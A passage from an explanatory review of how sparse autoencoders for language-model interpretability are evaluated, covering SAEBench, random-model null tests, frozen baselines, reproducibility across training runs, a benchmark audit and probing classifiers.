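The other danger is that two SAEs meant to have the same L0 may end up with different values. TopK designs let the developer set L0 directly, but with a sparsity penalty the developer can only aim for a value. Suppose two equally good designs both score 0.60 on RAVEL at an L0 of 40 and 0.65 at an L0 of 80. If a developer aims for 40 with both and one ends up at 80, that one will seem better by 0.05. On the autointerp score, the same mismatch would probably make the other one look better. Plotting each design's scores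 over a range of L0 values avoids both problems.

### How far the results go

SAEBench shows that designs can rank differently on reconstruction and on tasks. The paper compares curves for the different designs but does not calculate how well each summary statistic predicts each task score. Chanin calculated rank correlations between SAEBench's measures, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average correlation was 0.44 for four SAEs that differed greatly in design or L0, and 0.08 for four variants of one Matryoshka design. These averages include many pairs of tasks as well as pairs of a statistic and a task, and four SAEs are very few to rank. Still, they suggest that the measures correlate moderately when the differences between SAEs are large and hardly at all when they are small, as they are for most new designs.

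The five best results out of eight are also less independent than they may seem. SCR and TPP use the same two datasets, biographies and Amazon reviews, which also supply some of the sparse probing tasks. Matryoshka SAEs were designed to reduce absorption. The drop in absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 is still probably the strongest single result, because it is so large and has a clear cause.

Some of the patterns disappear in other settings. On Pythia-160M, the reconstruction results were similar to those on Gemma-2-2B, but Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model representing concepts such as professions less well. That seems plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The advantage also shrank or vanished in narrower dictionaries. Bussmann and colleagues found no clear advantage for Matryoshka SAEs on models trained to play chess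 and Othello, where researchers know many of the relevant features. On chess, the Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than the others at high L0.

SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks. All the SAEs did much better at sparse probing than classifiers that used individual entries of the activation. Those classifiers scored 0.65 and are an easy baseline. On RAVEL, a method that learned its own directions from labelled examples scored 0.87, while the two Gemma Scope SAEs that Chanin tested scored about 0.70.

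## Can the usual scores tell a trained dictionary from a random one?

Some of the usual scores can partly distinguish a trained dictionary from a random one. Explained variance falls clearly when researchers fix part of an SAE at random values, but the average autointerp score can stay high even when the language model itself has random weights. These results come from null tests, in which researchers apply a method to a case where there is nothing to find. In a well-known example from brain imaging, a standard analysis detected apparent brain activity in a dead salmon.

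Suppose 90% of SAEs that have found real features get an autointerp score above 0.85, and 80% of SAEs that have found none do too. Someone who starts out 50% confident that an SAE has found real features should be only about 53% confident after seeing such a score, since 90/(90 + 80) is about 0.53. If only 5% of the SAEs without real features scored that high, the same score would justify about 95% confidence.

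A null test shows different things depending on what is random. If the language model has random weights, a high score can't reflect anything the model has learned. If part of the SAE is random, a high score can't depend on what that part would have learned.

### Random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the ordinary trained models with four altered versions:

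- One replaces every weight with random noise that has the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix it came from.
- One does the same but keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input.
- One uses the model's actual starting weights, from before any training.
- A control keeps the trained weights but replaces each token's embedding with fresh noise, so the same word has a different vector every time it appears.

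The scores come from fuzzing, a variant of detection that marks tokens, applied to descriptions of 100 latents sampled from each SAE. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the three randomised models overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Explained variance in the randomised models was also generally closer to the trained model's than to the control's. In small models such as Pythia-70M, the randomised versions had relatively low autointerp scores, but the gap between trained and randomised versions narrowed as the models got larger.

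Loss recovered can't serve as a test here. A random model predicts text very badly with or without an SAE, so there is no performance to recover.

Token entropy did separate the trained models from the randomised ones. For each latent, the researchers took the texts on which it fires most strongly and calculated the share $\pi(v)$ of its total activation that fell on each vocabulary token $v$:

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v) \log \pi(v)$$

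A latent that fires only on the word "span" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of about 2.1. Average entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. It tended to be lower in randomised models, whose latents did not become more complex with depth.

This suggests why the autointerp scores matched. Even with random weights, a transformer gives each word a consistent vector at the input, and later layers preserve enough of it for an SAE to learn a latent for that word. The description of such a latent, such as "fires on 'span'", is easy to test. The control removes the consistency of the input vectors, and its scores fell to near chance.

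Heap and colleagues put this more generally. If an activation is a sparse sum of features, $x = Dz$ with most entries of $z$ equal to zero, then a random weight matrix $W$ turns it into $Wx = (WD)z$. The directions change, but the same sparse $z$ describes the data, so an SAE can still find it. Random networks might also make their inputs sparser. In toy experiments with word vectors and with Gaussian noise, SAEs achieved a better trade-off between sparsity and explained variance after the data had passed through a random two-layer network. The researchers do not determine which effect matters more.

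Other researchers saw the result mainly as a problem with the score. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argued that single-token latents are the easiest to describe, and noted that all three sample latents from random models were of this kind. Another commenter expected SAE latents from random networks to be much worse than those from trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had already run a similar control in 2023, on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of the latents fired on single tokens, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for the rest.

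Heap and colleagues largely agree. They say that SAEs may capture more from trained models than from random ones, and that the aggregate autointerp score doesn't show this difference. Their result is therefore weak evidence against SAEs but strong evidence against relying on a mean autointerp score without a random-model baseline.

### High explained variance with few true features

Explained variance can be high even when most of the dictionary is wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so it had the capacity to represent the correct dictionary.

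When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a latent in the BatchTopK SAE with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, so it was possible to find them.

The researchers then made the features' frequencies uneven, as they are in real models. The rarest features appeared about once in 316,000 activations, and the most common appeared in about 6% of them. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

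Part of this gap arises because, with frequencies spread this way, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, so an SAE can explain a lot of variance with those alone. It can approximate some of the rest with wrong directions, because its 3,200 latents densely cover the 100-dimensional space. The rarest features may also have been too rare to learn, but rarity can't explain the failures when all features were equally frequent.

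The artificial features fire independently of one another, unlike real features. The researchers repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, whose features are correlated, and TopK again recovered features best.

### Freezing half of the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions on real activations. The frozen-decoder version keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value and trains only the encoder. The frozen-encoder version keeps the encoder's directions random and trains the firing thresholds and the decoder. The soft-frozen-decoder version lets each latent's direction move but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

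The table shows their averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The frozen-decoder results come from the version with better reconstruction, whose random directions have the same covariance as real activations.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
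| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The paper concludes that its baselines match trained SAEs, citing scores of 0.69 against 0.72 on one-latent probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be edited without disturbing others. But the probing score comes from the frozen-decoder baseline and the RAVEL score from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline came close to the trained SAEs on every test. The soft-frozen baseline scored 0.13 lower on five-latent probing, and the frozen-decoder baseline scored 0.17 lower on RAVEL.

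Each restricted SAE still has a trained half, and a score sometimes depends only on that half. Probing and autointerp use only when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn useful firing patterns, so it can still score well on probing. The frozen-encoder SAE is the more relevant null test for these two scores, and it does clearly worse than the trained SAE on autointerp. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE's latents averaged 0.90. The soft-frozen SAE, whose encoder can learn freely, averaged 0.88.

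On one-latent probing, the frozen encoder scores 0.638, well below the trained SAE's 0.721 but well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the frozen encoder's advantage over guessing to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will line up with almost any concept by chance. The frozen encoder's score is also close to the 0.65 that SAEBench reported for classifiers using a single entry of the activation. A developer who reports 0.72 on this task should measure the gain over a random dictionary of the same size, because a comparison with guessing makes the SAE look better than it is.

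RAVEL needs a similar correction. An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, because it never changes the intended fact but always preserves the others. One restricted SAE on Llama-3-8B had failed completely, with an explained variance of zero and probing accuracy of exactly 0.5, and it still scored 0.485. On a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 and restricted ones 0.48 to 0.52, so probably none of these SAEs was much use for editing in those layers.

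L0 and the share of dead latents could not distinguish trained SAEs from frozen ones. L0 was the same by design, and 0.1% of latents were dead in trained SAEs, compared with at most about 1% in frozen ones. Explained variance was the most sensitive measure. Trained SAEs scored significantly better on it in all 30 of the paper's comparisons, compared with 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL.

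### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen SAE gives the closest match to a trained one, so the paper's argument depends heavily on how much it can learn. Korznikov and colleagues describe the permitted changes as "vanishingly small", but the geometry suggests otherwise. A direction $d$ of length one that has a cosine of 0.8 with its random start $r$ has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

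where $u$ is perpendicular to $r$ and training is free to choose it. If $u$ points along a real feature, the latent has a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 entries, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02. The learned part can therefore be almost 30 times as large as chance would produce.

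By the paper's calculation, the probability that an arbitrary true feature has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any latent's starting direction is below $10^{-315}$. The soft-frozen SAE therefore can't closely match such a feature, though its directions may still carry information about it.

The researchers also tried tighter limits. The table combines their results with those for a fully frozen decoder that started from the same kind of random directions:

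| Minimum cosine with random start | Largest learned component | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how little RAVEL and probing scores change between limits of 0.80 and 0.95. The drop from 0.95 to fully frozen seems more informative. Removing the last 0.31 of learned component cuts RAVEL from 0.681 to 0.562 and explained variance from 0.691 to 0.430. This small component contributes a lot to both scores, so the soft-frozen SAE is better described as a partly trained dictionary than as a random one. Probing doesn't follow this pattern, presumably because the encoder was free to learn in every row.

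The way SAEs train gives some reason to use the baseline. In one JumpReLU SAE, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, when most directions had barely moved, and ended at 0.86. Korznikov and colleagues hypothesize that SAEs may get most of their reconstruction from small adjustments to random directions, a pattern known as lazy training.

They also infer that TopK's success on artificial data doesn't carry over to real models, because restricted TopK SAEs did about as well as trained ones on Gemma. But by their own argument, these scores can't show whether an SAE has found true features, so TopK may still have found more of them in Gemma.

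Their broader conclusion is easier to accept. They call the work a critique of evaluation methods, and they advise developers to train the frozen baselines alongside any new design and judge the gap between them separately for each score. For probing and autointerp, the frozen encoder should be the main comparison.

### Do the same latents come back?

Another check is to retrain the same SAE from a different random initialisation. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using the same data in the same order. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

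Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents shared 42%. Even with nine SAEs on that model, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. Overlap fell with wider dictionaries or higher L0 and rose with longer training. It was much higher for a very small dictionary. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained an SAE with 15 latents five times, and 93.3% of latents matched on average.

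Thirty percent is low for anyone who hoped that an SAE would list the model's features, but it is far above chance, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost never have a cosine of 0.7. The shared latents also can't have stayed close to their random starts. If two unit-length latents each keep a cosine of 0.8 with unrelated starts, the learned part of each has length 0.6. Even if they learn exactly the same thing, the cosine between them is only about 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. Latents that match at 0.7 must have moved much further than the soft-frozen limit allows.

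Some of the unmatched latents are interpretable. In one run, a latent fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. Failing to find a deception latent in one SAE is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception, since another run might have produced one.

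Comparing SAEs from one public collection can overstate their agreement. Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope used the same random seed, so similar latents in two of them may partly reflect shared initialization.

### Different latents for the same subspace

Two runs can learn different latents that span the same space. Suppose one SAE uses the four directions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), and another uses (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Both sets span the same four-dimensional space, but every direction in one set has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every direction in the other, so none match at a threshold of 0.7.

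Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found signs of this in 96 TopK SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable. Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but they were concentrated in a lower-dimensional region of the activation space that stayed nearly the same from run to run. In a synthetic test, features confined to a two-dimensional plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, while the other features nearly always reappeared. Massive activations, which Delisle and Tan studied, are another source of such ambiguity.

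Masking the unstable latents reduced explained variance and raised the model's loss much less than masking stable ones did, even when the researchers masked four times as many because unstable latents fire less often. Substrings were mentioned in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11.3% for stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that shared subspaces may not explain every unstable latent.

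Their comparison of designs shows that choosing an SAE by explained variance can favour less reproducible latents:

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

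Among the TopK SAEs, raising L0 improved reconstruction but made the latents less stable. This tradeoff can be avoided, since the JumpReLU SAE reconstructed as well as the last TopK SAE with a third as many unstable latents. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of latents in the TopK setting were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Stability also distinguished a trained model from a random one, which autointerp scores had failed to do. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply and most latents were unstable, even though detection scores could still be high. This result comes from one small language model, but it is the most direct evidence that agreement between runs measures something the autointerp score does not.

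### Should developers report agreement between runs?

The usual scores are a poor substitute for directly measuring how closely two SAEs' latents match. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5 million to 500 million tokens and compared the smaller runs with the largest. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, loss recovered at 5 million tokens was only modestly below the full-data result, and one-latent probing was about the same. But only 2% of latents closely matched those of the full-data SAE, and 29% did at 50 million tokens.

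Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose reporting the average similarity between matched latents from two runs:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \lvert \cos(d_i, d'_{m(i)}) \rvert$$

Here $d'_{m(i)}$ is the partner of latent $i$ under the best one-to-one matching. They reached an average of 0.80 with TopK SAEs on language-model activations. This is consistent with the 30% figure, because an average and a share above a threshold can differ widely. If half the pairs had a cosine of 0.99 and the other half 0.61, the average would be 0.80, but only half would count as shared at a threshold of 0.7.

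In a synthetic test, consistency between runs rose and fell with recovery of the true features. TopK SAEs reached a similarity of 0.97 to those features, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. However, the test had only 16 features in eight dimensions, and the SAEs had the correct width and sparsity, which are unknown for a real model. On real activations, Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more reproducible than TopK ones, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, so the synthetic result is a weak basis for choosing a design.

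High agreement across runs would still not prove that latents are correct, because every run can make the same mistake. The training objective rewards feature absorption in every run, so a "starts with S" latent that fails to fire on "short" could reappear under every seed.

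## How reliable are the benchmark tasks themselves?

The SAEBench tasks vary widely in reliability, and two are too unreliable to support a conclusion on their own. In May 2026, Chanin, one of SAEBench's developers, published an audit of six of its measures and advised researchers to stop using spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). Both ablate a set number of latents and measure the effect on classifiers. The audit also covered autointerp, RAVEL, sparse probing and sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. Some of the evidence that SAEs with better reconstruction do worse on tasks comes from SCR and TPP, so the audit weakens part of that case.

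### Scoring the same SAE five times

A benchmark score depends partly on chance, such as which texts the evaluator samples and which latents it selects for autointerp. To measure this, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed, so any difference between the runs is noise in the test.

| Measure | Mean score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
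|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

The last column gives the smallest gap between two SAEs, each scored once, that is statistically significant at the 95% level. If one run has a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, the cutoff comes from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. It is 2.776 instead of the usual 1.96:

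$$|\Delta|^{*} = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

Suppose one SAE scores 0.820 on sae-probes and another scores 0.800. The gap of 0.02 is 2.5 times the minimum of 0.008, so the first SAE really does score higher. On TPP with 50 latents, the same gap between scores of 0.114 and 0.094 is only a quarter of the minimum of 0.083, so another pair of runs could easily reverse the order.

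Averaging several runs lowers the threshold slowly. By the audit's formula, five runs of each SAE lower it to about 1.46 standard deviations, or 0.031 for TPP. The audit gives a rounded figure of 1.0, which is lower than its formula produces. A developer would need ten runs of each SAE to detect a TPP gap of 0.02.

The thresholds also depend on the SAE. Chanin repeated the test on a smaller Gemma SAE, a GPT-2 SAE and a Llama 3.1 SAE, and described the standard deviations as varying by up to about a factor of two, but the audit's detailed results show larger differences. For TPP with 50 latents, the standard deviation was 0.003 on the Llama SAE and 0.025 on the smaller Gemma one. For SCR with 500 latents, it ranged from 0.007 to 0.060. A close comparison of two SAEs should therefore use noise measured on those SAEs.

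RAVEL's noise is low only in its overall score, which had a standard deviation of 0.001. The two scores it averages, one for changing the intended fact and one for preserving the others, had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. Their errors nearly cancel, presumably because edits that succeed more often at changing the intended fact also disturb the others more.

The audit also changes how to read the earlier comparison between two Gemma Scope SAEs of different widths. The narrower one beat the wider one by 0.034 on one-latent sparse probing, just under the noise threshold for single runs. Since each score was an average of five runs, the gap is probably real. But both SAEs scored 0.763 on one-latent sae-probes, so the narrower SAE's advantage seems to come from the first test's datasets or how it trains its classifiers. On SCR with 10 latents, the gap was 0.113, which is far too large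 to be noise, but it is unclear whether SCR measures anything useful.

### Checking scores against known features

Chanin used *SynthSAEBench*, which has 16,384 known features, to test whether the scores reflect the quality of an SAE's latents. Each artificial activation is a weighted sum of a few feature directions plus a constant, the same form that an SAE assumes. The benchmark arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. Each tree has one feature at the top and three levels below it, and every feature above the lowest level has four children. A child can be active only when its parent is, and two children of the same parent are never active together, much as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both. Base firing rates range from 40% for the most common features to 0.05% for the rarest.

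Because the true features are available, an evaluator can calculate two scores that are impossible to calculate for a real language model. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the consistency score described earlier, except that it matches the latents' directions with those of true features instead of with another run's latents. The other score, F1, treats each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best. Suppose a feature is present in 80 activations and its latent fires on 100, of which 60 contain the feature. Precision is 60/100, recall is 60/80, and F1 is

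$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

The same latent could still have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the feature, because MCC measures whether the directions are right and F1 measures whether latents fire at the right times. At high L0, latents fire too often, so F1 usually falls while MCC stays level or rises.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, covering five designs and seven L0 values, and built synthetic versions of three tasks. A sparse probing task, for example, might be to predict whether features 17 and 1,098 are both active. The table gives the rank correlation between each task's scores and MCC across the 35 SAEs. A correlation of 1 means the task ranks the SAEs in the same order as MCC.

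| Task | Fewest latents | Intermediate | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, combined features (1, 4, 16 latents) | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
| Sparse probing, single features (1, 4, 16) | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best, but its correlation dropped to 0.49 for single features with 16 latents because the task had become too easy. Almost every SAE scored above 0.99, although their MCC values ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

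TPP had no correlation with MCC at its usual setting of 10 latents, and its correlation with F1 was −0.69. It correlated better with MCC on tasks about rare features, which SAEs that small weren't expected to learn. Chanin suggests that TPP may be responding to latents that mix common and rare features.

SAEs with higher MCC did generally score better on SCR with 10 latents, but they scored worse with 500. Chanin also built a perfect SAE, whose latents had the exact directions of the 4,096 most common features and fired exactly when those features were active. Even with 10 latents, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect SAE on SCR.

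The audit does not explain this, but a likely reason is that SCR ablates the same number of latents in every SAE. If one latent fully represents gender, ablating nine more can only remove other information. An SAE that spreads gender over ten latents loses less of that information. With 500 ablations, the penalty for representing a concept in a single latent would be much larger, which fits the negative correlation.

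The result for SCR also depends on the batch size used to train the classifier, which has nothing to do with the SAE. In one set of tasks, SCR's correlation with MCC was 0.79 with batches of 16 examples and 0.54 with batches of 64. Both figures include the perfect SAE and some deliberately damaged ones.

Another argument against SCR seems weaker. When Chanin changed how often or how strongly the synthetic features fired, SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from −0.10 to +0.90. But each version of the data had only five trained SAEs, and rank correlations among five items vary a lot by chance. Sparse probing's correlation with MCC varied just as much on the same data, from 0.00 to +1.00, and the audit still recommends sparse probing.

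SCR does detect incorrect latent directions, a fault that probing misses. On a real Gemma SAE, Chanin shuffled the latents' directions, so that each latent fired as before but added another latent's direction to the reconstruction. Scores on sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp, which depend only on the latents' firing, barely changed. SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero and RAVEL from 0.697 to 0.290. TPP fell from 0.046 to 0.004, but this drop is less certain because TPP is so noisy. If researchers stop using SCR and TPP, RAVEL is the only audited task left that tests an SAE's directions, and SAEBench supports RAVEL only for Gemma models.

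Nobody has checked RAVEL or autointerp against true features, because the synthetic data include neither a language model for RAVEL to edit nor the real text that autointerp needs.

Good results on synthetic data may also fail to carry over to real models. In a March 2026 post, *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes*, Chanin described asking Claude Opus 4.6 to improve SAEs on SynthSAEBench. Within about two days, Claude raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, matching classifiers trained directly on the true labels. Chanin could not confirm the gains on language models, where one of the main changes seemed to break the SAE at its original setting. He suspected that Claude had tuned the design too closely to one synthetic dataset. Unlike the synthetic features, real ones may not all be single directions. A benchmark task could therefore pass on such clean data and still give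 misleading results on a language model, though a task that fails there probably has a real problem.

### Following scores through training

We would expect a good measure to improve as an SAE trains. Chanin trained four SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each, using the BatchTopK and Matryoshka architectures at L0 values of 50 and 100. Reconstruction, autointerp, overall RAVEL and both kinds of probing score improved in all four. SCR and TPP fell in all four when the test ablated 50 or more latents. With 10 latents, TPP rose in all four, but SCR fell in both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 and 0.05 over the 1.4 billion tokens that Chanin analysed.

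No setting of TPP passed every test. With 10 latents, TPP rose during training but had no correlation with MCC. With 500 latents, it had a correlation of 0.60 with MCC but fell during training.

These declines are weaker evidence than the synthetic results, because they count against a measure only if training improves an SAE in every respect. Training rewards feature absorption, and Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens often had less absorption than those trained on 500 million. If absorption spreads a concept over more latents, ablating a fixed number of latents removes less of the concept, and SCR should fall. The audit did not measure absorption, so this explanation remains possible.

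Most developers want to compare similar SAEs, which is harder. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, which differed only in how many nested portions of the dictionary each training step used. Each variant was trained from three random seeds. For each of 34 scores, Chanin calculated how much of the total variance came from the choice of variant:

$$\text{variant share} = \frac{V_{variant}}{V_{variant} + V_{seed} + V_{checkpoint}}$$

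The other two terms are the variance between training runs of the same variant and the variance between checkpoints of the same run. For SCR with 20 latents, the variant accounted for 15% of the variance, the training seed for 68% and the checkpoint for 17%. Retraining the same variant therefore changed the score far more than switching to another variant did.

Pure noise would produce a variant share above 20% less than once in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 scores exceeded it:

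| Score | Variant share |
|---|---|
| Share of latents that are alive | 78% |
| Cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction | 40% |
| Explained variance | 39% |
| Mean squared error | 39% |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 27% |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 25% |
| RAVEL | 25% |

The audit counts four of these as reconstruction measures. One is really the dead-latent statistic, and the other three measure the same error in closely related ways. The language model's loss with the SAE inserted, which is used to calculate the loss-recovered statistic, had a variant share of only 16%.

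To compare designs, a developer therefore needs to train each one several times, because the minimum reliable difference applies only to individual SAEs. A gap of 0.02 on sae-probes shows that one SAE scores higher than another, but retraining both might change the result. On one-latent sparse probing, the training seed accounted for 71% of the variance. Chanin estimates that testing a single change properly can easily cost more than $1,000 in computing.

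All of these training experiments used one layer of one language model. The Matryoshka runs were also short, at 300 million tokens, and three seeds per variant give only rough estimates of the shares.

### Which SAEBench findings survive?

The main conclusion of Karvonen and colleagues, that better reconstruction does not reliably bring better task results, survives without SCR and TPP. Some of their narrower findings do not:

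| SAEBench finding | Evidence left without SCR and TPP |
|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAEs do best on many tasks despite middling reconstruction | Absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing |
| ReLU SAEs do worse than other designs on many tasks | Absorption and RAVEL |
| Wider dictionaries can do worse | Absorption, with mixed results from probing |
| Matryoshka SAEs separate concepts better as they get wider | Little, since their absorption got slightly worse |
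| Removing a concept works best at a moderate L0 | None |

The remaining evidence for Matryoshka SAEs is uneven. Chanin left the absorption metric out of the audit because it diagnoses one specific fault, so its noise hasn't been measured, but noise is unlikely to explain the roughly tenfold drop described earlier. RAVEL is precise, but nobody has validated it. Sparse probing tracks true features, but Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that its scores fall in a narrow range and don't separate designs well. The best independent support for Matryoshka SAEs is their lead in MCC and F1 on *SynthSAEBench*.

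SCR may deserve a little weight at 20 latents, the setting that SAEBench emphasised, because its correlation with MCC was still positive there and Karvonen and colleagues reported gaps of 30% to 40% between designs. Chanin's advice is stricter, but others have not yet followed it. Ghosh and colleagues reported both measures in October 2026, and *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) calculated both with 2 to 100 ablated latents.

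### Are reconstruction scores more trustworthy?

Reconstruction scores were by far the most precise in the audit. Chanin compared the spread between the four SAEs trained for 1.5 billion tokens with the fluctuation between checkpoints of the same SAE. The ratio was about 14 for explained variance, which is a reconstruction score, 5 to 7 for sae-probes and 1.8 for autointerp. This precision could be a reason to go back to reconstruction scores, but a precise score may still measure something that doesn't matter for the task.

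The best Matryoshka variant differed between two measures, though each measure gave the same result for all three seeds. The variant with one nested portion per training step had the best explained variance, as expected, since nesting makes reconstruction harder. The variant with two portions scored best on sae-probes with five latents.

The audit's summary rates the validity of reconstruction measures as "high" without giving a correlation. That rating is hard to reconcile with *SynthSAEBench*, which Chanin also co-wrote. One of its experiments used Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one after another. When the researchers packed the benchmark's features into fewer dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, these SAEs explained more of the variance, but their MCC and F1 fell.

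## Do better summary statistics give better classifiers?

Better summary statistics mostly do not give better classifiers. In the largest test so far, SAEs with a higher L0 gave better classifiers, but wider dictionaries and newer designs made little difference. Classifiers that use SAE latents have also usually done worse than those that use the raw activations, though they have done better in a few settings, including one commercial deployment.

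### Why classification is a fair test

A probe can check each prompt for a hidden malicious instruction with very little extra computation, because it uses activations the language model already computes. David and Fomin (2026) note in *Prompted to Discriminate* that software agents built on language models increasingly rely on such probes to catch harmful inputs before the agent acts.

Probes are also easy to evaluate. Most studies report the AUC (or AUROC), which is the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a spam probe gives two spam emails scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three ordinary emails scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The spam email scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one spam and one ordinary email, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

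An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. With plenty of labelled data, there is little reason to expect them to help. But a dense probe, which uses every entry of the activation, has thousands of weights and can easily fit chance patterns in the data when it has only a few examples. If one latent already represents spam, a probe on that latent needs to learn little more than a threshold. Researchers therefore hoped that readable latents would help when training examples were scarce, mislabelled or unlike the cases the probe would later classify.

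### The quiver of arrows

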